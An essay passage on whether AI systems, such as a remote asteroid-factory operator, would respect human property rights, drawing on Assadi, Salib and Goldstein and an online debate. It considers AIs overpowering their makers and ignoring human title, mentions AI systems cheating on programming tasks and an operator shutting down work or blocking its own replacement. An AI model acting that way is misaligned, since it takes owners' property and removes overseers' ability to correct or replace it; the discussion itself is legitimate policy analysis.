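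Assadi lists situations in which the argument fails. A single dominant AI would have no peers to worry about. AI systems that coordinate perfectly would not need property rules to settle their disputes. The argument also fails if a separate and far more advanced society suddenly meets human society, as the British met the Tasmanians around 1800, after the Tasmanians had been isolated for some 10,000 years. British settlers killed many of the Tasmanians and took all their land. Assadi contrasts this with Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach, whose businesses developed under the same property law. Amazon doesn't rob him, although he may understand nothing of its methods.

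Distance can produce any of these exceptions. A lone operator on an asteroid has no neighbours whose respect for property it needs. If the belt instead had fifty mines, and their operators came from several developers, owned stockpiles and lent to one another, they would want a register of who owns what. If one operator seized a human-owned factory, the others might refuse its beams or stop recognising its claim to its stockpile. But if all fifty operators were copies of one model, they might act together as a single owner. Salib and Goldstein say much the same of copies that have identical goals and can coordinate. A colony at another star that had kept its own register for a thousand years would meet people from Earth much as the British met the Tasmanians, as outsiders to its system of property.

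### Whether the register would include humans

Fifty operators that needed a register could also leave humans out of it. Much of an online debate in January 2026 over whether people could ever own galaxies concerned this possibility. Sceptics argued that a property right is an entry in a government database that counts only while someone strong enough backs it. AI systems more powerful than any government could ignore the entry, as the Spanish ignored the Aztecs' claim to their gold. They might respect one another's claims to avoid fighting, but that agreement would not include humans. Even an AI that always obeyed the law could persuade people to sign everything away, as customers persuaded Claudius to give discounts.

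Assadi reads the history of conquest differently, arguing that conquerors rarely took everything, partly because it was easier to govern through people whom everyone already obeyed. He told AXRP that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. This may not reassure shareholders, because the Aztec nobles kept their rank but lost control of Mexico, and Assadi accepts that taking *part* of a weaker group's property can be rational.

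Another argument that human title might survive depends on how AI systems are trained. Developers already train them to follow a written specification, which is roughly to serve users well, obey the law and accept changes only from certain people. A chief executive who tried to add a clause giving himself control of the world would have to get it past the safety staff, the shareholders and the government. If AI then improves very quickly, developers may not have time to replace this method, and superintelligent systems would keep using the existing companies, money and share registers. Proponents present this as one of several possible futures, and agree that humans would own nothing if the training failed.

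The sceptics reply that training to a specification is already failing, since AI systems cheat on programming tasks in ways their specifications forbid. That may be a narrow fault, because training sometimes rewards this cheating. The sceptics also object that developers wrote the specifications for chatbots, with little thought for a system that could overpower its makers. A third objection seems the most serious for an owner, because it applies even if training works perfectly. Ordinary shareholders don't write the specification. A small committee of executives and officials might write it, and an AI that obeyed the committee could ignore everyone else's shares. The committee might still find it convenient to divide the gains by shareholding, but its members could just as easily split them equally among themselves.

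If the training argument is right, the AI operator of an asteroid factory would deliver the beams even if it had no rights and no share of the profits. It would still have to know whose instructions counted. After thirty years the company might be bankrupt, with two creditors sending contradictory orders. An instruction to obey the law wouldn't settle who owned the beams as long as title to mined material is in dispute.

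Filan raised a related objection to Assadi's scheme. If developers can train an AI system to hand over its wages, they can presumably train it to leave people's property alone, so it wouldn't need rights. Assadi replied that the first systems may be easy to train, but later ones will drift from their makers' aims, and people will want another protection in place by then. An operator that had been learning on its own for decades is a good example of the later systems he means.

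### The power to keep and the right to keep

An operator that nobody can reach or cut off has the power to keep everything the factory makes, but this power doesn't give it a legal right to the output. The sceptics in the debate over galaxies are predicting who would hold power, without suggesting that AI systems would deserve the galaxies.

Salib and Goldstein argue for a limited right to own property, as does Assadi. The operator would own what it had bought or what others had agreed to pay it. Neither work argues that running a factory makes the operator its owner. If an operator with these rights kept the company's beams, it would break its contract, and the company would still have title to them. The company could then sue the operator itself, which it can't do while the law treats the operator as equipment.

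In return, the company would no longer own the AI operator. Assadi told AXRP that people could still own land, companies and chip factories, but not AI systems, which would be free to refuse work. Developers might have little reason to build such systems if they couldn't recover the cost. He suggested that developers could train the systems to pay their wages back willingly, or that the law could give the developer a stake of less than 100% in each system's earnings.

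An AI operator's freedom to refuse work would be especially costly for owners in space. If Luna could resign from the shop in San Francisco, Andon Labs would start another agent the same afternoon. With the same freedom, the operator of an asteroid factory could lawfully shut down the furnace and stop working. The company could send a replacement by radio, but the first operator runs the computers that would have to accept it.
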